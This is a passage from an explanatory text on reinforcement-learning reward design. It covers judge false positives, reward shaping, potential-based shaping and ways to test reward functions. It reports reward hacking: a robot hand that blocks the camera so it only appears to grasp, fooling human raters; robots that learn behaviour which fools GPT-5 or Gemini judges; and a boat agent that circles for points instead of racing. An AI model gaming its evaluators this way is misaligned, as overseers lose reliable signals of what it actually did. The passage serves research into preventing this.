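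In general, if a share $s$ of attempts succeed and the judge accepts a share $a$ of successes and $f$ of failures, the deserved share of rewards is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,f}.$$

When $s$ is small, lowering $f$ helps far more than raising $a$. Accepting every success instead of 90 percent would raise the deserved share only from 27 to 29 percent, while accepting 1 percent of failures instead of 5 percent would raise it to 65 percent.

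The next table applies the formula to measured rates. The web judges' rates are from Rosset and colleagues' first set, and the GPT-5 rates are from *OSCAR* (2026), where GPT-5 agreed with people on 78 of 100 robot videos.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Deserved rewards if 2% succeed | Deserved rewards if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 27% | 95% |
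| GPT-5, robot videos | 66% | 10% | 12% | 87% |
| WebVoyager | 76% | 45% | 3% | 63% |
| WebJudge | 67% | 22% | 6% | 75% |
| Universal Verifier | 68% | 1% | 58% | 99% |

A judge can therefore look reliable on a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures and still give mostly undeserved rewards to a beginner. The real figures could be better or worse, because a beginner's failures may be easier or harder to recognise than those in the test set.

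### How training finds the judge's mistakes

A learner can still learn the right behaviour from a judge that sometimes rewards failure. If the judge accepts 90 percent of successes and 5 percent of each kind of failure, a success earns 0.9 on average and a failure 0.05. The errors slow learning, but the learner still earns the most reward by succeeding.

If the judge instead accepts the same 5 percent of failures every time, those failures earn an average reward of 1, more than the 0.9 for a real success. The learner repeats whatever earned a reward, so these failures become more common, and the false-positive rate measured before training no longer applies. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty graders for language models, concludes that a systematic error is exploitable only if the learner can reach whatever triggers it.

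OpenAI saw this in its 2017 work on human comparisons. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. Some of its early movements had happened to look like a grasp, and the people comparing the clips had little sense of depth because they saw a two-dimensional picture. The reward model trained on their answers scored this view highly, so the hand learned to produce it reliably.

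*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect with current judges. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but a judge model called Robometer often gave high scores for opening the upper drawer. At first, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17 percent of attempts and failed by opening the upper one in 14 percent. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 11. Training on rewards from the simulator's own record of the drawer raised the success rate by 14 points and hardly changed the wrong-drawer rate.

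They explain this with a standard result about training that penalises the learner for moving too far from its original policy. If the original policy produces an outcome $x$ with probability $\pi_0(x)$, the ideal new policy has

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda},$$

where $r(x)$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose either drawer scores 0.8, all other failures score 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The middle drawer then goes from 17 to 35 percent of attempts, the upper drawer from 14 to 29, and other failures from 69 to 35. A mistake doesn't have to score higher than success to become more common. It only has to score higher than the outcomes it replaces.

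A designer could easily miss this problem because the success rate does rise and the judge looks accurate overall. It scores a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but most failures barely move anything and are easy to recognise. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, that falls to 54 percent, close to chance. The trained policies made the same mistake on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 24 percent.

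Sometimes the learner never learns the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent training to fit a nut onto a peg earned more and more reward from a vision-language model but never succeeded. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that robots training on rewards from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro quickly discovered behaviour that looked successful to the model but wasn't. These results are compatible with those of Baumli and colleagues. Opening an app changes the whole screen and may be hard to fake, while a nut can be very close to its peg without being on it.

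### Reducing the errors

OpenAI fixed the false grasp by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. A second camera could also help, since a side view can show that a hand blocking the front view of an object is actually beside it. Chen's model uses ten images from the main camera and the last image from each extra camera, but Chen did not measure the benefit of the extra cameras separately. The evidence for showing several moments is stronger. On unfamiliar robots, the model scored a random success above a random failure 89 percent of the time with all the images and 78 percent of the time with only the final one.

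New human labels during training help because they cover the behaviour that the learner has just discovered. Singh and colleagues' results with the robot arm are strong evidence for this, and Christiano and colleagues found the same in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips came from a beginner, so they probably included few examples of the skilled play that the reward model later had to judge. But new labels don't help if the behaviour also fools the people giving them, as the false grasp did.

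The designer can also combine the results of several judges, known as an ensemble. If three judges each accept 5 percent of failures and 90 percent of successes, make their mistakes independently and must all agree, they accept only about one failure in 8,000. When 2 percent of attempts succeed, 99 percent of the rewards would be deserved. But if all three judges have the same blind spot, the learner can still exploit it. Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks, choosing clips this way made the results worse.

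Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *VeriCUA* that different kinds of evidence help more than repetition when checking the work of computer-using agents. Running their verifier three times in the same way was only slightly better than the best single run, while adding a run that looked at images improved results further.

The verifier can also check the underlying state of the computer. After the agent has finished, the verifier inspects the application, lists the requirements and looks for evidence on the screen and in files and databases. It treats the agent's report of success as a claim to check. If the evidence is insufficient, it gives no verdict, which counts as a failure here. The table shows the percentage of failed attempts that each method accepted as successes.

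| Method | Phone tasks | Desktop tasks | Scientific software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judging screenshots | 15% | 28% | 25% |
| Model-written script checking the state | 17% | 26% | 22% |
| VeriCUA | 8% | 14% | 5% |

Access to the state was not enough by itself. The scripts did little better than the screenshots, partly because a model that writes a script without first inspecting the application may check the wrong place. On the phone tasks, letting VeriCUA read files as well as the screen helped it reach a verdict more often but didn't reduce false positives. VeriCUA's lower error rates are probably due in large part to its strict rules about evidence and to its giving no verdict in 18 to 30 percent of cases.

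In a simulator, the designer can change the images that the model judges. Luo and colleagues redrew each video so that any object the instruction didn't mention stayed in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then no longer looked like progress. Training on Robometer's scores for these videos raised success by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 2, about the same as training on the simulator's record. Redrawing the videos requires knowing where every object is, which is much harder outside a simulator.

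Scripts written for a particular task can be very reliable when they accept an attempt. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a manual check of every attempt accepted by the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, found no false positives. The scripts rejected some real successes, such as a spreadsheet with the new column in D when the script checked only C. When successes are rare, rejecting a success is usually a less harmful error than accepting a failure. If 2 percent of attempts succeed, a script that accepts half of the successes and 0.1 percent of the failures will still give 91 percent of its rewards to real successes. But if a script always rejects the same valid method, the learner will stop using that method.

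## Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning

A learner can only learn from a score or a judge if it sometimes succeeds. A reward is sparse if it is zero on nearly every step, such as 1 for clearing a maze and 0 otherwise, and dense if most steps earn something that reflects progress. A sparse reward is easier to get right, because the designer only has to recognise the final result, but an untrained learner may never earn it.

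### When the learner never finds the goal

Suppose a game offers four moves at each step, ends at the first wrong one, and gives a reward of 1 after twenty right moves in a row. A learner that moves at random wins about once in $4^{20}$ games, or once in a trillion. If all the estimates of $Q$ start at 0, the update rule leaves them unchanged until the first win, because each reward and each next estimate is also 0.

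Language models start with a lot of knowledge, but they can get stuck in the same way. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce one exact film quotation, rewarding them only if the whole quotation appeared. Qwen2-7B produced it about 3.5 percent of the time before training. It made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the task. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and never learned it.

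Clay and colleagues also tried a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the quotation. A slightly closer answer earns slightly more. For a mathematics problem, they gave partial credit for each of five steps in the solution. They conclude that a correct and sufficiently dense reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never produced before.

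Adding intermediate rewards to the original ones is called reward shaping. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its main purpose as turning sparse feedback into dense feedback so that training converges faster. The learner trains on $R + F$, where $R$ is the original reward and $F$ is the shaping reward.

### Rewarding each step towards a pellet

Suppose one pellet is left, five squares away along a corridor. Eating it earns 10 and ends the episode, moves carry no penalty, and the discount factor is 0.99. To help the learner find the pellet, the designer adds a reward of 1 for every step towards it and nothing for a step away.

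Walking straight to the pellet now has a return of 14.5. But stepping forward and back repeatedly earns 1 on every second step, for a return of about 50, so the best policy is to pace back and forth forever and never eat the pellet.

A penalty for moving doesn't always stop an agent from going back and forth to collect intermediate rewards. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which every move loses 1 and a step in the right direction gains 3. A step forward earns 2 after the penalty and a step back loses 1, so the pair earns 1. The goal is worth 100, but without discounting, the agent can earn more than that by repeating the pair enough times.

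Knox points out that a learner given +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 otherwise maximises the number of steps it takes towards the goal. It can increase that number by pacing back and forth. Giving 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 otherwise removes this incentive. However, the designer then has to know which steps lead to the goal, and in a maze the shortest route to a pellet may begin with a step away from it. The reward also becomes wrong if the goal moves.

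*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early case, in which a learner had to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm report that they first rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. About half of each circle leads towards a distant goal, so the learner earned a reward on every lap without losing any on the way back.

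### CoastRunners

The boat-racing agent mentioned earlier found a similar loop in a commercial game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people would say the aim of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

OpenAI ran the game in Universe and included it in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. This assumption was reasonable for human players, who pass the targets on their way to the finish.

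The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them. It drove in a large circle, timing its turns to hit each target just as it came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It never finished the race, but its average score was about 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way.

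The targets work like a shaping reward. They guide a player around the course as long as each one gives a reward only once, but a target that reappears rewards the player again without further progress, just as the step towards the pellet does. A better learning algorithm would not have helped, because the agent had found a plan that earned more reward than racing.

### Rewarding changes in potential

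Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without creating such loops. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. The shaping reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The learner gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

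$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these cancel. The same happens to every state in between. This is called telescoping, and it leaves only the two ends. If $U$ is the original return, the return with shaping is

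$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The learner's choices can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, because the episode starts in $s_0$. So if the potential of the final state is 0, shaping adds the same amount to every plan. As shown earlier, adding a constant to every reward favours long episodes, but shaping adds this amount only once per episode, whatever its length.

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the pellet. A step from five squares away to four now earns $5 - 0.99 \times 4 = 1.04$, and the step back loses 0.95. The table shows the discounted returns.

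| Plan | No shaping | +1 towards, 0 away | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the pellet | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Pace, then eat the pellet on step 99 | 3.7 | 36.4 | 8.7 |
| Pace forever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |

Every figure in the last column is 5 more than the figure without shaping, because the potential at the start is −5. Walking straight to the pellet is the best plan again. The learner also gets immediate feedback on its first step, which the original reward didn't provide.

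### Conditions for the guarantee

The discount factor in the formula has to match the one in the return. If the return is discounted but the added reward is the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the intermediate terms don't cancel exactly, and the total added reward depends on the route.

Klassen lists two further requirements for the case without discounting. There must be a final state that the learner cannot leave and where it earns no more reward, and every policy must eventually reach that state.

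The potential must also be 0 wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A learner starts at a potential of 0, one step away from two states that end the episode. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the learner earns $1000\gamma$ for reaching the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for reaching the second, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

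Setting the final potential to 0 solves this, because the last step then takes back any potential the learner has gained during the episode and makes up for any it has lost. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step doesn't, because the states just before the end may also have different potentials. Setting the final potential to 0 can look strange in Pac-Man. If the potential is minus the distance to the pellet, a learner caught three squares away gets a shaping reward of +3 at the moment of capture. The +3 only makes up for the shaping rewards it missed by not reaching the pellet, and the learner still receives the full penalty for being caught.

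Time limits count as endings too, so the potential should be 0 when one is reached. Otherwise, in a game that stops after 100 steps, the learner has a reason to finish near a pellet that it has no time to eat. But if the training program treats the limit as an interruption and adds the estimated value of the last state, as Knox recommends, the potential should keep its usual value, because the learner is trained as if the game continued.

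The learner doesn't need to see the potential, because the terms it adds to the reward cancel along any sequence of states. A designer with access to the game's memory could therefore use the true distance through the maze as the potential, even if the learner sees only 16 bits.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward function, apart from multiplying the rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Such a change may be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to know how that game works to be sure.

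### Choosing a potential

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how fast the learner finds it. Suppose many pellets remain and the potential is minus the distance to the nearest one. When Pac-Man eats a pellet and the next is 15 squares away, the potential drops from −1 to −15. The step onto the pellet earns 10 from the game but loses 13.85 through shaping, so the first time a beginner eats, it receives a reward of −3.85. The learner will eventually discover that eating is worthwhile, but this shaping reward makes that harder.

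A better potential estimates everything left to do. Klassen describes a test by Ng and colleagues in which a learner has to collect numbered flags in order. The potential depends on how many flags remain, so collecting one raises it. In a simpler grid, where a move succeeds 80 percent of the time, the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, or roughly minus the number of steps needed.

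The ideal potential of a state is the highest return the learner can expect from it. With this potential, the best move has an expected value of 0 and every worse move has a negative one, so the learner doesn't need to look ahead. However, a designer who knew these values could use them to choose moves directly and would have little need for a learner.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for a learner with a table of $Q$ values, this kind of shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the starting estimates. Given the same experience, a learner with shaping and one with the adjusted starting estimates make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates, which is true of most standard methods.

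A potential is a first guess at the value of each state, and a bad guess can slow learning. If the estimates start too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Estimates that start too high encourage exploration, because every place the learner tries turns out worse than expected. When the values are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting their starting values directly instead of adding a shaping reward. A neural network has no such table, so the shaping reward may be more practical there.

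### Why this would not repair CoastRunners

Potential-based shaping preserves whichever policy is best under the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. Suppose OpenAI had added a potential based on the boat's progress around the course. Each circle in the lagoon brings the boat back to where it was, so shaping would neither reward nor penalise circling overall. The agent would still earn more from hitting the targets than from racing, by the same margin.

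Shaping might have led the agent to the finish line before it discovered the lagoon, and it might then have kept racing. But that would depend on luck and limited exploration, and an agent that explored more thoroughly would still end up in the lagoon. A reliable fix has to change which plan yields the most reward, for example by rewarding the finishing position and giving no reward for targets.

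OpenAI suggested getting information about the task from sources other than the score. The agent could imitate people, who nearly always try to finish the race. People could also rate its attempts, and OpenAI thought that even very little feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could learn from many other racing games that finishing usually matters. OpenAI warned that this could also teach it the wrong lesson, such as treating driving off the road as a minor fault in a task where it is dangerous.

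### The best reward for a limited learner

Potential-based shaping assumes that the learner should have the same best policy as before. But real learners have limited time, memory and foresight, and may never find that policy. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function leads a given learner to the best results by the designer's own measure. They call this measure fitness, because they also had evolution in mind. If $h$ is everything that happens while the learner trains on reward function $r$ in environment $E$, and $F(h)$ now stands for its fitness, the optimal reward function is

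$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h)\big].$$

The average is over the environments the learner might face. Later work, including *Strong Mitigation* by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, calls this the optimal reward problem.

In Singh, Lewis and Barto's first experiment, a learner lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by 1 each time it eats. Drinking adds nothing to its fitness, but it can't eat while thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

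Rewarding the learner only for eating worked very badly. The best reward function also penalized thirst slightly, giving −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The size of this difference mattered a lot. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the learner avoided thirst but ate too little.

In a second experiment, the food was in boxes, and in one version the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function in that version gave a small advantage for opening boxes. The learner practised opening them while they were empty, so it could eat as soon as food appeared.

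Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, linked the benefit of added rewards to the learner's limits. Their simulated bird searches three corridors for worms, and the designer wants it to eat as many as possible. They added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place, which encourages it to search systematically. When the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead, the bonus helped, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, the bonus no longer helped.

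In another version, the bird couldn't see a worm until reaching it and couldn't remember where it had looked. Trained on a reward for worms alone, it ate about 0.009 worms per 1,000 steps, fewer than the 6 it would have eaten by moving at random. With the best mixture of the two rewards, which gave the bonus almost seven times the weight of the reward for worms, it ate 75. A bird that remembered where it had looked ate 115.

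A potential based on the distance to food could also help the 16-bit Pac-Man agent, which looks only four steps ahead. A four-step plan ends before the game does, so the potential at its end is not 0, and plans that finish closer to food are rated higher. Grześ notes that shaping for planning depends on this final potential.

### Rewarding only the outcome

These results seem to conflict with common advice. Knox recommends that designers "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and cites similar advice from two standard textbooks. Sutton and Barto's book suggests putting knowledge about good behaviour into the starting policy or the starting value estimates instead of the reward. Wiewiora showed that, for a learner that stores its value estimates in a table, putting this knowledge into the starting estimates is equivalent to potential-based shaping.

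A designer can mostly avoid the conflict between rewarding only outcomes and adding intermediate rewards by keeping two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that adds shaping for training. Singh, Lewis and Barto judge every reward function by how many meals the agent eats, which is purely an outcome. Knox accepts shaping as an optional addition once a reward function describes the task correctly without it. With both functions, the designer can plot the two returns during training and notice if the shaped return rises while the true one does not.

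Many designers don't separate shaping rewards from the true reward. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and found that 13 used shaping, for instance to keep the car near the centre of its lane. Of the eight of these they examined in full, none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or used a recognised safe shaping method.

Searching for an optimal reward also has practical drawbacks. Singh, Lewis and Barto had to simulate thousands of lifetimes in a tiny world, and the reward they found was tailored to one learner. As Sorg and colleagues' bird example shows, a bonus that makes up for a learner's weakness helps less once the weakness is gone.

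### Sparse and dense rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent results don't favour either type of reward overall, so it helps to check first how often the learner already succeeds. Many current methods for language models compare several attempts at the same task, and if every attempt earns 0, the model learns nothing from that task. A model that succeeds on 3.5 percent of attempts has a 25 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but at 0.5 percent the chance is only 4 percent. The two models that Clay and colleagues tested with the quotation started with these per-attempt success rates, although they also differed in size.

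*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards for agents that plan trips with search tools. A plan succeeds only if it meets every requirement, including staying within budget and making basic common sense. All rewards came at the end of a run, so "dense" here means partial credit for a plan that meets some requirements. The table shows success rates for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

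| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Credit for each complete group of requirements | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Partial credit for each requirement | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Partial credit first, success only later | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

The two smaller models did best when the reward changed from dense to sparse during training, and the largest did best with partial credit throughout. But these differences are small compared with the gain from any of the rewards. Wu and colleagues had first trained all three models on successful examples, so even the smallest succeeded 7 percent of the time at the start. This probably explains why rewarding only success worked so well.

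When a learner can find the goal by itself, a dense reward may only speed up learning. The agent in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a crystal to a target orientation. It learned more slowly with −1 per step and +100 at the target than with rewards for turning the right way, but it eventually performed equally well. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained language models to put the pieces of a document in order. On one model, rewarding only a perfect order worked about as well as giving partial credit, though the researchers suspect that the stricter reward makes training less stable.

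Partial credit can also make performance worse. *ACE-SQL* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into database queries, in which one part selects the relevant columns. Rewarding only an exactly correct selection improved that part by 2.7 points, compared with 0.8 for a dense reward that gave partial credit. The dense reward also made the whole system 1.5 points worse than before training. The researchers suggest that it favoured selections that looked reasonable but were incomplete, and a query can fail if one column is missing.

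Another approach divides up the final reward without adding to it. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) does this for language models with Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a payoff among contributors. Each part of an answer receives a share of the final reward according to its estimated contribution. Without discounting, the total for each answer stays the same, so the best answer does too. Like potentials, this method preserves any mistakes in the final reward.

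A dense reward can also make a model worse at other tasks. Wu and colleagues tested their travel planners on seven sets of factual questions, which the models could answer with a Wikipedia search tool. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9 percent before reinforcement learning. Training with partial credit for each requirement, which worked best for travel planning at that size, lowered its average to 36.7 percent. The version that got credit only for complete groups of requirements averaged 42.9 percent.

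## Testing and revising a reward function

Most designers write a reward function, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and then adjust the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 percent of 24 surveyed reinforcement learning experts had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports the same method for all eight self-driving papers whose reward design process could be determined.

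### How experts tune rewards

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward. Most were PhD students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent in a version of the food and water grid from the previous section. The true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent wasn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The designers of the ten best agents would each get a $10 bonus.

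A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97 percent of the participants added something else, such as a reward for not being thirsty. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward function and checked whether it also got the best true score. 25 of the 30 reward functions passed this test when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. In that second layout, 53 percent of the experts had therefore written a reward that failed to describe a very simple task.

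Participant 25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), being both was worst (−1), and hunger alone (0.3) was better than thirst alone (−0.35). This ranking is reasonable for single moments, but it makes drinking forever and never eating the best policy. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for ten steps (10) and walks back hungry and thirsty (−9), for a total of 3.7 in 28 steps. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it gets about 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 in the same time.

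Eighty-three percent of the participants set rewards by ranking single states like this, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

The other problem was overfitting, here meaning tuning a reward to one learning algorithm so that it works badly with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant 20 dropped a reward that scored 138,092 over training with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

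Booth and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they tested 5,196 reward functions automatically. They ranked the functions by true score under one discount factor and again under another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. They tested only one small task, so the figures may not apply to other tasks. But a designer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor should test the reward again.

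Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. A designer can use it to tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward. If an agent's behaviour makes the designer realise that the task itself needs a different description, the designer should revise the true reward to match.

### Ranking sample behaviour before training

Since many of these mistakes concern totals, a designer can catch them by adding up the rewards along some sample trajectories (records of what happens in a run) and checking whether the better ones earn more. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task compares pairs of trajectories, and a program compares the same pairs by their returns. The score is

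$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two agree, $Q$ the number on which they disagree, $X_0$ the number of ties only in the returns and $Y_0$ the number of ties only in the person's judgements. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In the resetting Pac-Man maze from earlier, suppose one pellet is left, 40 steps away, and a fresh maze offers 2 points per step. The table ranks four trajectories from best to worst for a designer who thinks getting caught is worse than wandering about.

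| What happens in 40 steps | No bonus | Bonus of 100 | Bonus of 100, capture −150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the maze | −30 | 70 | 70 |
| Wanders safely | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Gets caught at once, then plays a new maze | 30 | 30 | −70 |
| Wanders, then gets caught | −90 | −90 | −190 |
| Coefficient | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The bonus fixes one of the two wrong pairs. To fix the other, the designer has to raise the penalty for capture above 120.

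A score of 1 applies only to the pairs in the sample. If the designer hadn't thought of getting caught on purpose, the third row would be missing and the reward with no bonus would also score 1. The sample can also include gambles to test how the reward accounts for risk.

All the trajectories should start from the same state, or from the same distribution of starting states, because potential-based shaping changes each return by an amount that depends on the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues proved that such shaping never changes the ranking if this condition holds and the task has no time limit.

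Eleven practitioners chose between reward functions for the food-and-water grid. With the coefficient, they were 41 percent more successful at picking rewards that trained good agents, and 82 percent preferred having it.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. All of them could see which of two trajectories an expert preferred and the return each trajectory earned under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards touched down on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for agents trained on the other five participants' rewards. With groups this small, the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points,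 so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a 30 percent lower workload, though they still adjusted the weights an average of 44 times.

To avoid this work, the same researchers trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, which replaces each agreement or disagreement with $\tanh(\alpha\,\Delta G)$. Here $\Delta G$ is the difference between the two returns and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the result changes. This value stays between −1 and 1, so one mislabelled pair can do only limited damage, whereas the usual training loss for preferences keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in the answer opposite to the label. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, the new method matched or outperformed the usual one.

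### Crashing, standing still and going in circles

Some trajectories belong in every sample because many reward functions rank them wrongly. Suppose a car earns 1 for each stretch of road it drives and loses 1 for a crash. Knox points out in a lecture that driving four stretches and then crashing earns 3, while staying parked earns 0.

Published reward functions have the same fault. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return.

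For all nine, they also worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If $p$ is the probability of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, and crashes happen halfway, then

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of the trip in km}.$$

The intersection reward discussed earlier allows a 1 in 11 risk of collision if we ignore its step penalty, or one crash per 10.5 crossings' worth of driving. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allows a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the US. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety isn't the standard.

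Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty at the level people would accept and treating any leniency as temporary shaping. The penalty in training starts low and rises to its true value as the car improves, in case a realistic penalty would teach a beginner never to drive at all.

To check for loops, the designer adds up the rewards for a sequence of moves that brings the agent back to where it started. If the sum is positive, the agent may circle forever, like the boat in CoastRunners. For subtler loopholes, Knox and colleagues recommend taking a trajectory with the unwanted behaviour and changing it just enough to remove that behaviour. If the original earns more than the edited version, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

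Listing the outcomes that matter also helps designers check that the reward includes each of them exactly once. A driving reward that omits passenger comfort does not penalize violent braking. One with separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs counts the damage to the car twice.

### Comparing rewards without running the environment

A designer who already has a trusted reward may want to know whether another one, perhaps shaped, clipped or learned, is equivalent to it. Adam Gleave and colleagues (2021) and Blake Wulfe and colleagues (2022) proposed ways to measure the distance between two reward functions without training agents. The alignment coefficient can also make this comparison, with the trusted reward taking the place of the person. It would show, for example, that clipping Atari rewards can reverse the ranking of chasing ghosts and eating dots.

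All these checks need trajectories, and collecting bad ones can be dangerous or expensive. Nobody should give patients the wrong dose of insulin to provide examples of failure. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, introduced a method called EARS that uses imagined trajectories instead:

1. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and one a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. They also write code for each feature and estimate the range of its total over a run.
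2. A program draws random totals from these ranges. Each set of totals is an imagined trajectory, even if no real run could produce it.
3. A labeller chooses between two imagined trajectories that differ in at most two features, for example fewer critical cases under a long lockdown or more cases under a short one.
4. The program finds weights for the features that fit all the answers so far. It then picks the next pair to be one on which the remaining possible weights disagree strongly.

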